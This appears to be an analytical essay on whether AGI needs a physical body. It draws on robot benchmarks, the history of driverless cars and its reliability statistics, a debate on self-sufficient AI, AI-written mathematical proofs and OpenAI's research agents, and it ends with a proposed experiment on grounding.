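The same models still have great difficulty controlling a robot's hands. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid in household and industrial tasks. The models get five practice attempts at each task and can keep only their notes and code. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of 100 attempts. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they loaded only five dishes in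 90 attempts at filling a dishwasher.

Some of this difficulty comes from the controls. In a separate experiment, Robocurve had Astra try to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average computing cost of $164. With new software that let the same model send several commands at once, it succeeded every time, in about 4 minutes and for $13. A language model may therefore be better at moving objects than its results with slow controls suggest, though 4 minutes is still slow for this task.

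### What founders and executives predict

The people who make predictions about robots and AGI usually sell robots. Their forecasts are also often about different things:

| Who | Commercial interest | Prediction | About AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Jang, 2024 | Led AI at 1X, which makes humanoid robots | AGI with and without a body will arrive at about the same time | Yes |
| Elon Musk, March 2026 | Runs Tesla, which is developing the Optimus humanoid | Tesla will probably be first to make AGI in humanoid form | Yes |
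| Wang Xiaogang, August 2026 | Co-founded the AI company SenseTime and chairs a robotics company | A breakthrough by late 2027, then four to five years to wide use | No, useful robots |
| Gao Yang, September 2026 | Co-founded the robot company Spirit AI | A breakthrough like GPT-3 by about mid-2027 | No, robot models |

A lot of money depends on such expectations. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reported that Physical Intelligence was negotiating in October 2026 to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. Investors who value a company without revenue that highly must expect its models to become far more general than they are now. The founders may be right, but the money gives them a reason to emphasize early dates and broad ambitions.

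Musk's prediction is weaker than it sounds, because Tesla could be the first to put AGI in a humanoid even if another company had built AGI in a data center years earlier. He also has a personal stake, because delivering a million robots is one of the goals in the pay award that Tesla's shareholders approved in 2025. His earlier dates for Optimus were too optimistic. In July 2024, he expected Tesla to have useful humanoids working in its own factories the next year, but in January 2026 he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development.

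The Canadian company Sanctuary AI set out with a similar ambition in 2018. It wanted to build humanlike intelligence in general-purpose robots, and regarded a humanlike body as part of the way to achieve it. Its co-founder and chief executive, Geordie Rose, left in November 2024, before the company had succeeded. One company's failure is only weak evidence against the idea, since Sanctuary had far less data and computing power than Generalist has now. But it does show that a company's sincere commitment to developing general intelligence through robots is not evidence that this approach will succeed soon.

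Jang argued for his forecast on the grounds that developers of robots and of language models were facing the same engineering problems, such as handling huge amounts of data and getting a system to predict when it is likely to fail, so the solutions should arrive together. But two fields can share engineering problems without having the same data. Since 2024, language models have learned to prove major theorems, while the best robot models have learned to pack phones. Even if Jang is right, robots would not bring AGI sooner, because on his account AGI without a body would arrive at about the same time.

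Wang forecasts that robots will come into wide use in about 2031 or 2032, a year or two after the Metaculus median for general AI. Robots in wide use would collect far more data than Generalist does, but on that schedule most of it would arrive too late to speed up general AI, so robot data would have to help while fleets are still small. Driverless car fleets are already much larger than humanoid robot fleets, and their developers have been collecting data for much longer.

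## Driverless cars as a record of how long physical competence takes

By June 2026, cars run by Google's sister company Waymo had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Teslas have driven another 18 billion with software in control and a person supervising. Waymo's cars now crash much less often than people do. But Waymo took eleven years from the start of its project to offer a public service in one city, and nobody has shown that the driving taught the cars to do anything except drive.

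### From the desert to fourteen cities

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. None got as far as eight miles. Five finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six finished a race through mock city streets with other traffic. This quick progress made driverless taxis seem close.

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. The project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, an American road safety institute. Growth then sped up, and by September 2026 the service was in 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*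 (2026). Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles and one year to drive the next 10 million. At its spring 2026 average of 3.9 million miles a week, it drives 10 million miles in under three weeks.

Tesla launched its own taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with safety monitors in the cars, and later removed most of the monitors. It also sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while the driver watches the road.

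| Fleet | Who supervises in the car | Miles driven | Published safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxis | Nobody | 271.3 million by June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes than people |
| Tesla taxis without monitors | Nobody | 3.1 million by 18 October 2026 | No injuries |
| Tesla owners' cars using FSD | The owner | 18.0 billion by 24 November 2026 | One serious collision per 6.0 million miles |

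The evidence is best for Waymo, which compares its cars with human drivers in the same parts of the same cities. IIHS independently checked the comparison for 2021 to 2024, leaving out scrapes and other incidents that an ordinary driver wouldn't report to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. The cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

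Waymo's cars still need help from people. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) counts 1.53 million rides in California in September. Over the whole quarter, remote staff helped a car about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. According to IIHS, no vehicle can yet drive itself under all conditions.

Tesla's taxis have a much shorter record, with no injury crashes in 3.1 million miles. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* reports Tesla's estimate that human drivers would have had about nine over that distance. A fleet as safe as Waymo's, which has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, would be expected to have about two, with about a one in eight chance of having none. So Tesla's record suggests that its taxis are safer than the average driver, but it can't show whether they are as safe as Waymo's.

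On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous taxi miles. Its count of miles without a monitor had passed 6 million only eight days earlier, according to Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*, so the 10 million probably includes supervised driving.

Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the result for owners' cars, which measures the software and an attentive driver together. Teslas that people drove by hand, with emergency braking and similar aids active, went about 2.0 million miles between serious collisions. The combination seems safer than the driver alone, but the result doesn't show how the software would do without anyone watching.

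### Predictions and what happened

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in one city in 2020 |
| Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla started with 10 to 12 cars in June 2025 |
| Tesla, 2025: a taxi service for half the US population by the end of the year | Seven metropolitan areas by September 2026, one of them still with monitors |
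| Musk, January 2026: safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data | 18 billion miles by November, with unsupervised driving in owners' cars promised for 2027 |

Teslarati's *Tesla confirms Robotaxi is heading to five new cities in the U.S* reported the 2025 goal when Tesla was already likely to miss it. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* lists the seven areas.

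Musk's estimate of 10 billion miles, quoted in techyes' *Tesla 10 billion miles unsupervised fsd robotaxi elon musk*, is the most relevant to robots because it predicts how much experience a skill requires. Tesla began driverless taxi rides in limited areas before its customers had driven 10 billion miles. At 18 billion, it still required those customers to watch the road, and *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) gives 2027 as the new date for when they can stop. No particular total seems to have been the threshold. Companies that expect a certain number of hours of robot data to be enough could easily make the same mistake.

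### Why the last failures take so long

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra in *Asterisk*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls that about ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly. People thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%, but it was very hard to predict how long that would take.

Raising reliability from 99% to 99.99% means cutting errors from one in 100 situations to one in 10,000. Engineers then need a hundred times as much driving to find the same number of errors. The remaining errors also have less in common. A car that has learned to steer around a mattress on the freeway may still respond wrongly when a police officer waves it through a red light.

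It takes just as much driving to check that a fix works. Suppose engineers want to know whether an update has halved the number of failures, so they drive the old and new versions the same distance. If the old version fails 24 times and the new one 12 times, the difference is 12 and its standard error is √(24 + 12), or 6. A difference of two standard errors is reasonably good evidence that the update helped. Each version therefore has to drive far enough for the old one to fail about 24 times:

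miles per version = 24 / failures per mile

If a car meets one difficult situation per mile, the 99% version fails once in 100 miles and the 99.99% version once in 10,000. The last column shows how long Waymo's fleet, driving 3.9 million miles a week, would need for each version.

| How often the old version fails | Miles per version | Time for Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 miles | 2,400 | 6 minutes |
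| Once in 10,000 miles | 240,000 | 10 hours |
| Once in 1 million miles | 24 million | 6 weeks |
| 1.09 times in 100 million miles | 2.2 billion | 11 years |

Early test fleets were much smaller. A hundred cars each driving 300 miles a day would take over two years to drive the 24 million miles in the third row.

The rate in the last row is the US death rate from road crashes when the RAND Corporation studied the problem in 2016. Suppose a car is tested to show that it is no deadlier than that, and nobody dies during the test. At *r* deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in *M* miles is e^(−*rM*). That chance falls to 5% when *M* is about 3/*r*, or 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives from RAND's study. In the study itself, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, the requirement sometimes reaches hundreds of billions of miles. Waymo's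 published results cover 271 million miles up to June 2026, which the company says is still too few for a statistically significant conclusion about deaths.

Developers can avoid some of this driving because near misses are more common than crashes, and a simulator can replay a rare event as often as needed. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But engineers can simulate only what they have seen or thought of. A bigger fleet encounters unforeseen problems sooner, but engineers can't start fixing them until a car has encountered them.

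### Driving compared with other skills

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared AI's progress at driving with its progress at other tasks. It measured progress by "time horizon", which is how long a human takes to do tasks that an AI system completes successfully in half of its attempts. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing about as fast. The horizon of Tesla's driving system, FSD, doubled only about every 20 months.

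A hundredfold improvement takes about 6.6 doublings. That is eleven years at the 20-month doubling time for driving, and just under four years at seven months, METR's long-run figure for software. METR (2026) re-estimated the software trend with new tasks and got the same seven months, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still mainly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the driving figure dates from 2025.

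That figure is rough. METR took the average distance between drivers' takeovers from a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps, then converted miles to minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers occur at a constant rate, half of all drives will have had one after 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the average interval, so a car that averages 100 minutes between takeovers has a horizon of 69 minutes. Owners may use the software mainly on roads where they trust it, which would make it look better than it is. METR considers it a bigger problem that Waymo, which is probably far ahead of Tesla, doesn't publish the necessary data. The 20-month figure therefore covers only Tesla's software, and the best driverless cars may have improved faster.

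Tesla's slow progress didn't come from a lack of driving. Owners drove roughly 6 million supervised miles in 2021 and 4.25 billion in 2025, according to Teslarati, an increase of about 700 times. If the horizon doubled every 20 months throughout, it grew only about fivefold in those four years. On these figures, each doubling of reliability came with about 15 times as many miles a year. Tesla also improved its software and computers, so it would be generous to credit the miles with the whole gain. (Miles driven are also only a proxy for training data, because a company doesn't have to train on every mile.)

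### Whether the cars learned anything else

Experience in one city helps with driving in another. Waymo uses its sixth-generation system in new cities and is adapting it to a new car, the Hyundai Ioniq 5.

There is very little evidence of any benefit outside driving. Cotra says that self-driving cars are more general than the factory robots of the last century, because they deal with a wide range of sights, but that they can only drive. They often have special-purpose parts, such as a route planner, that would be useless for folding laundry.

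Developers trained these systems only to drive, so their lack of other abilities doesn't prove that driving data can't help a network learn them. Researchers could test this the same way as Generalist's claim, by checking whether a network trained to drive learns other skills faster than an untrained one.

Driving probably benefits more from general knowledge than it contributes to it. Waymo puts its experience at over 300 human lifetimes of driving, while a teenager can learn in a few dozen hours. She already knows that a child may run after a ball that rolls into the road, and that a man with a white cane may not see her. A machine with that knowledge might also need far fewer miles. If so, better general AI would bring good driverless cars sooner, rather than the reverse.

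### AI that could sustain itself without people

In their debate, Cotra and Lee consider a much more demanding physical milestone, self-sufficient AI. If every human died, such an AI could keep its power plants running, repair its robots, mine raw materials and make more chips, so that its population kept growing.

Self-sufficient AI is a milestone well beyond AGI. A system could match people at every office job, and even assemble Metaculus' model car, while still relying on human miners and electricians. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years, while Lee's median is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

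Cotra thinks humanoid robots are held back more by their AI than by their hardware, as she believes driverless cars were. She says companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, though the robots aren't very useful yet. If AI became good enough to control them, many would already be available for it to use.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too. Robots can dance, but they have trouble picking something up without crushing it. They also wear out, and a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is not economically viable, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger.

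Lee's example of how long deployment takes is a delivery robot from Starship, a box on wheels that brings people lunch at four miles an hour. When he saw it at George Mason University six years before the debate, it worked well and he expected such robots to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and low profit margins held them back, since they didn't need any major breakthrough. He expects the step from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, durable robots to take 10 to 20 years.

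The number of robots working at once depends heavily on how long each one lasts. If companies make 10,000 humanoids this year and double production every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years and will pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. If the robots last, Cotra's date is possible, provided about 10 million are enough. If each one fails for good after a week, only about 100,000 will be working at any time in the tenth year.

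They also disagree about tacit knowledge, which people use but haven't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, or a sufficiently general AI will read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

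Lee accepts that if people with cameras and earpieces carried out its instructions, an AI could run a society perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace those people. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, because someone would have to be at each mine and up each telephone pole to do the 1% of the work that robots can't.

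Cotra also thinks superintelligent systems in a data center might avoid the need for humanoids by directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological, self-replicating machines. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. This route would also require AI far beyond AGI before the physical problem was solved.

According to Cotra, Lee wrote before the debate that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within 10 years. Much of the 40-year gap between their forecasts is therefore about factories, motors and repairs. Someone can accept nearly everything Lee says about robots and still expect AGI quite soon, if AGI is defined without physical tasks.

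### Why cars may be a poor guide

Driving has an unusually strict safety standard. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have a crash with a serious injury or death only about once every 4.8 million miles, and a taxi company has to do at least as well. A robot that ruins one shirt in a hundred might still be worth buying. A machine that needs physical experience only to reason better can repeatedly break cups in a laboratory, so AGI might not require most of the years that Waymo spent on rare failures.

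Launch dates also reflect rules and money. California still requires a monitor in Tesla's taxis, for example, and Lee points out that Waymo has to build cars and get permits even now that its technology works.

Newer models may also generalize better than the systems that early driverless cars used. In intellectual work, programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but coding, conversation and essay writing arrived at around the same time, through training on very broad data. Cotra expects physical work to follow the same pattern. Robots from Physical Intelligence and Generalist already attempt tasks that nobody trained them on, though they still fail often.

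In other ways, driving is easier than most physical work. A car has to steer, accelerate and brake without touching anything, while a robot emptying a dishwasher has to coordinate dozens of joints to handle every dish without breaking the glasses. Household robots can get by with less reliability than Waymo's cars but need much more dexterity, so they could take either more or less time than the eleven years Waymo needed to open in Phoenix.

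## Language models that advanced without bodies

In 2020, the year Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix, OpenAI stopped working on robots. Its robotics team had built a robotic hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, but co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who led the team, disbanded it that October. He explained why in a 2021 podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?*.

The team had expected robots to make a lot of progress by generating their own data and learning from it through reinforcement learning. But by the time of the interview, OpenAI had GPT-3, which was first trained to predict text, and Zaremba had concluded that such pretraining gives a model "100X cheaper IQ points". Robotics had no comparable data to pretrain on. He still believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued it, but OpenAI's goal was AGI, and he thought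 some components needed for that were missing.

Zaremba saw two ways for robotics to take off. Someone might find a natural way to collect a lot of data, or video models might become as powerful as text models. Such video models would be expensive, because a few small frames contain hundreds of thousands of pixels, while a word conveys a lot in a few bits. They would probably also be too big to run in real time. He preferred fields with one or two problems to fields with several.

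He gave the hundredfold figure in conversation and hadn't measured it. If it was anywhere near right, OpenAI's spending on robots in 2020 delayed AGI, because the same money would have bought more progress with text. That doesn't mean robots are a poor investment now, because Physical Intelligence's robots start with what a pretrained model has already learned, and Zaremba's team had nothing like that.

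VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021) suggested that OpenAI might build more capable general systems first and apply them to robots later. For example, a system that already understood video-game controllers and camera feeds might quickly learn to operate a robot by remote control. This was a good guess, since GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm.

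### What Demis Hassabis misjudged

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Google DeepMind, also expected that learning from language would be a dead end without experience of the world. DeepMind's original business plan listed the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" as an influential mistake. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) describes conversations in which Hassabis explained his earlier view and where he went wrong.

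Hassabis used to think that a system that had read all of Wikipedia would know quite a lot, but probably wouldn't understand that a dropped glass smashes, and could hardly know what a glass weighs without having picked one up. He now says that language is "more inherently grounded than we thought". He thinks language models learn grounding from the people companies hire to give them feedback, because those people have experienced the world directly.

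The feedback can't be the whole explanation, because it comes late in training and there is very little of it compared with the trillions of words a model has already been trained on. The people who wrote those words had dropped glasses too, so a model could have learned what happens to a dropped glass long before anyone rated its answers.

Hassabis also overestimated the variety of human life. Five or ten years earlier, he would have guessed that describing everything people might do took about 10^50 bits. He now puts the number of possible human experiences at around 10^13, because the internet has roughly fourteen trillion words and they seem to cover most of what people do. But a word count measures how much people have written, and they don't write down everything they do, such as every way they pick up a glass. His better evidence is that models trained on those words proved so useful,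 which he says he did not expect.

Hassabis changed his mind about how far text could go, but he still expects AI to need something more. The Decoder lists him with Silver and Sutton among those who see learning from experience, with the help of world models, as the start of a new era in AI.

### A theorem about addition and multiplication

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured the result in 1979. It concerns two calculations that look almost the same, although one is easy and the other is extremely hard.

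Take a square table of numbers. Choose one number from each row without using any column twice, and multiply the chosen numbers together. Do this for every possible choice and add up the products. The total is the table's permanent. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them instead of adding them. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4):

permanent = 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10

determinant = 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2

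*What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) works through the 3×3 table of the numbers 1 to 9 in order. The table's permanent is 450 and its determinant is 0.

A table with three rows has only six products, but one with twenty rows has about 2.4 billion billion. The determinant has a shortcut. Subtracting three times the first row from the second turns the small table above into (1, 2) and (0, −2). The determinant is still −2, but only one of its two products is nonzero. Repeating this kind of subtraction gives the determinant of a twenty-row table in a few thousand steps. The shortcut doesn't work for the permanent, because the same subtraction changes it from 10 to −2.

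Valiant's conjecture was that no other shortcut would work either, as long as it used only addition and multiplication. VP contains the formulas that such a method can compute in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size *n*, such as *n*³ or *n*¹⁰. VNP is a class of sums over a huge number of cases, and it includes the permanent. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that for large tables the permanent needs at least

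2^(c × (log *n*)^(4/3)) steps

where c is a positive constant. A fixed power *n*^k is the same as 2^(k × log *n*). However large k is, (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually grows past it, so no fixed power of *n* is enough. "Eventually" can be a long time. If c were 1, the bound would pass *n*³ only for tables with more than 134 million rows. The best method anyone knows takes about 2^*n* steps, which is far more than the bound, so the true cost may be much higher than the proof shows.

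In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) explains that both proofs first compress the calculation in some highly nontrivial way and then use diagonalization, an old method that builds something different from every item on a list. A computer has checked a Lean version of each proof. The theorem doesn't settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, because an ordinary computer can also manipulate the individual digits of the numbers (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?*, 2026). Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

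A model without a body thus answered a question about abstract structure that had been open for 47 years. This is strong evidence against the idea that a machine needs physical experience before it can reason well about abstract things. Chalmers's imaginary thinker without senses only had to work out that there are infinitely many primes. (The real models had an advantage over his thinker, since they had read what generations of mathematicians wrote.)

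OpenAI published AI solutions to 372 open mathematical problems in October. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received, which implies a list of more than 3,700, but these were problems that people had not solved.

Mathematics also suits an AI without a body, because it requires no physical measurements and a proof checker can reject a bad step immediately. An AI could excel at mathematics and still be unable to manage a project with vague instructions and half the information missing.

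### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers provide a less controlled test because they give AI agents whatever work comes up. OpenAI's 18 November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often the agents finished these tasks without help. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) adds figures for longer tasks.

| How long the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
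|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose the agents always finish 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks went from 26% to 72%, overall success would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. That would be a big change in seven months, so a different mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Researchers could also have delegated harder tasks as they came to trust the agents.

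The typical researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October. In a small poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. But people still had most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on pretraining credited every core idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and one credited it with key insights. For both models, researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named. Some also complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop".

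The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. They completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. All of this work happens on computers, so the lack of a body can't explain these differences.

Others see the same unevenness as a reason to expect AGI later. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI improving much more slowly on real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. His examples include a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

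"Messy, real-world tasks" don't always require a robot. The AI that manages the café has people to make the coffee, but it has to cope with problems like a late delivery or a confusing form. If that is where AI falls short, longer practice at running businesses would probably help it more than a robot body.

### Research first, robots afterwards

These results suggest a different short route to machines that can do everything people do. It would go roughly like this:

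1. AI agents take over more and more of AI research.
2. They find better ways for AI to learn, until some system matches people at all work that isn't physical.
3. Such systems then work on robotics. They write simulators, design controllers and decide which recordings are worth collecting.
4. Robots become competent at physical work.

On this route, capable robots are a by-product of general intelligence. OpenAI is explicitly attempting the first step, automating AI research. In a September report, it said it had met its goal of an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it saw many potential bottlenecks.

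Some evidence also supports the third step. In 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment, Project Fetch, in which two teams of employees with no robotics background had to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it finished six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. A large part of the benefit came from getting the robot's sensors connected and working, which is tedious and takes up much of a roboticist's time.

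This route also has physical limits, starting with computers. In an interview with Harry Stebbings, *Why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, Hassabis says, "The cloud is our workbench." Researchers have to test a new idea at a reasonable scale, or it may not hold up in the main system. A thousand AI researchers would have a thousand times as many ideas to test, but they would all have to share the same chips. To make and run more chips, people would have to build more factories and power plants.

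A simple formula shows what the slow parts do to the total. If a project takes *T* years, and AI speeds up a share *p* of it by a factor of *s*, then

new duration = *T* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a robotics program would take people ten years, with 60% of that time spent on thinking and programming and 40% on building hands, running tests and waiting for parts to wear out. AI that did the thinking and programming 20 times faster would cut the program to 4.3 years. AI that did them a thousand times faster would cut it to just over four years, so the extra speed would save less than four months. These shares are invented, and a good AI researcher might also shorten the physical work by choosing better tests, but it couldn't eliminate that work.

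The need for chips and power is a reason to expect the whole route to take longer, but it doesn't mean that the AI itself needs a body, since construction workers can build its data centers. Robots would ease that constraint only once they could build factories faster than people do, which is well beyond what they can do now.

A more awkward problem for the route is that people still come up with most of the ideas. If the agents mainly write code and watch training runs, they save researchers time but leave them the hardest part of the work. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long, according to Infobae. He may be right, but going from suggesting a change in conversation to running a research program is a large jump, and nobody has yet shown how long it takes.

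### Mistakes that more thinking doesn't fix

Language models still make mistakes that a child wouldn't, and many of these mistakes involve vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, developed from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question.

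Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning also helped far less with these questions than with text, which makes sense because a model that misreads a clock will reason from the wrong time. More computing power for reasoning has helped greatly with mathematics but may do little to fix this weakness.

The 73% applies to this exam, not to AI mistakes in general, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for questions that models get wrong. It is also stronger evidence about vision than about handling objects. Aw and colleagues' model learned to judge depth from children's video alone, so better training on recordings might fix much of the problem.

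Tests in which language models direct robots come closer to measuring physical skill. Andon Labs, which tests AI in practical jobs, published Butter-Bench in October 2025. A language model controls a robot vacuum cleaner in an office and must carry out the parts of a simple errand, passing someone the butter. For example, it must find the right package and wait until the person has taken it. The vacuum cleaner has no fingers, so the test measures how well the model plans and notices things, and hardly measures dexterity. The best model then available completed 40% of the tasks on average, while people controlling the same robot completed 95%.

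That result is more than a year old, and models have since improved at navigation. In Artificial Analysis' more recent humanoid test, they steered through a warehouse easily but almost always failed at laundry and dishes. Planning a route seems to be getting easier as general models improve, but handling objects remains hard.

The models in these tests already contained a great deal of knowledge about butter and laundry, but they had trouble using it through a robot at a speed that suited the robot. For AGI defined without physical tasks, this weakness matters only if it also appears in other tasks, such as reading a diagram.

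### Grounding at second hand

A supporter of embodiment might reply that the mathematical results don't show what an ungrounded system can do, because these models are already grounded. On this view, they got their grounding by learning from people who had bodies. Gurnee and Tegmark found a rough map of the world inside models trained only on text, and newer models have also processed photographs, run code and received feedback.

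Language models seem to borrow what they know of the physical world from people, but how much they have to borrow depends on the subject. An agent that writes software can run a program and get an error message directly from the computer, without needing a person to describe what happened. When the subject is a tomato, the agent usually depends on what someone else noticed and wrote down or photographed.

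Information theory makes the cost of this exact. Suppose everything a model knows about some fact *W* comes from a text, and the text came from a person's experience. Then

information about *W* in the model ≤ information in the text ≤ information in the experience

Imagine that a tomato has one of eight degrees of ripeness, all equally likely. Knowing which one takes three bits. A note that says only "ripe" or "unripe", with four degrees counting as each, supplies one bit. No amount of intelligence lets a reader recover the other two from the note, but someone who squeezes the tomato might get all three. (A thousand notes by different people about the same tomato could do better than one, which is partly why text has worked so well.)

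Definitions and axioms already settle whether a theorem is true, and the difficulty is in working out the answer, which can be done without handling any physical object. VP ≠ VNP is therefore about the most favorable case for a model that gets its knowledge second-hand, and success there is a poor guide to how such a model would do with a new material or an unfamiliar machine.

Ma and Narayanan answer the objection that digital environments carry too little information to stand in for reality by arguing that this limit is practical, not theoretical. That doesn't help forecasters much, because practical limits determine whether something takes five years or fifty.

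An experiment could separate direct from indirect grounding, provided it used objects that nobody has written about. Researchers could make fifty sealed boxes with different things inside, some loose, some on springs, some filled with sand. They would then take four copies of the same model:

- The actor controls a robot arm. It pushes and tilts the boxes however it likes and receives the camera images and force readings.
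- The watcher trains on the actor's recordings but chooses nothing.
- The reader gets a person's written account of the same trials.
- The control never hears about the boxes and spends the same amount of computation practising with software.

Afterwards, all four would answer written questions about what each box would do in a new situation, such as sliding down a ramp. They would also take tests on subjects unrelated to boxes.

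| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The reader does as well as the actor | Writing carries what matters, and indirect grounding is enough |
| The watcher beats the reader | Recordings contain something that words leave out |
| The actor beats the watcher | Choosing one's own actions adds something |
| The actor beats the control at mathematics or law | Physical experience helps with general reasoning |

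The writer of the accounts could easily spoil the comparison by including too little or too much detail. Two lines per box would lower the reader's scores unfairly, while a list of every force reading would effectively be a recording. The researchers should therefore try accounts of several lengths. If the reader's scores level off well below the watcher's as the accounts get longer, the limit comes from putting the information into words. Scores that keep rising would mean the shorter accounts were too brief.

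An experiment with fifty boxes could settle the first three comparisons but not the last, because nobody expects a few days of pushing boxes to make a model better at law. The last comparison needs thousands of hours of varied physical experience, and a control model trained with the same amount of computation on something else. A company with a collection like Generalist's already has the recordings to train the watcher, but it would still need a fleet of robots to train the actor.
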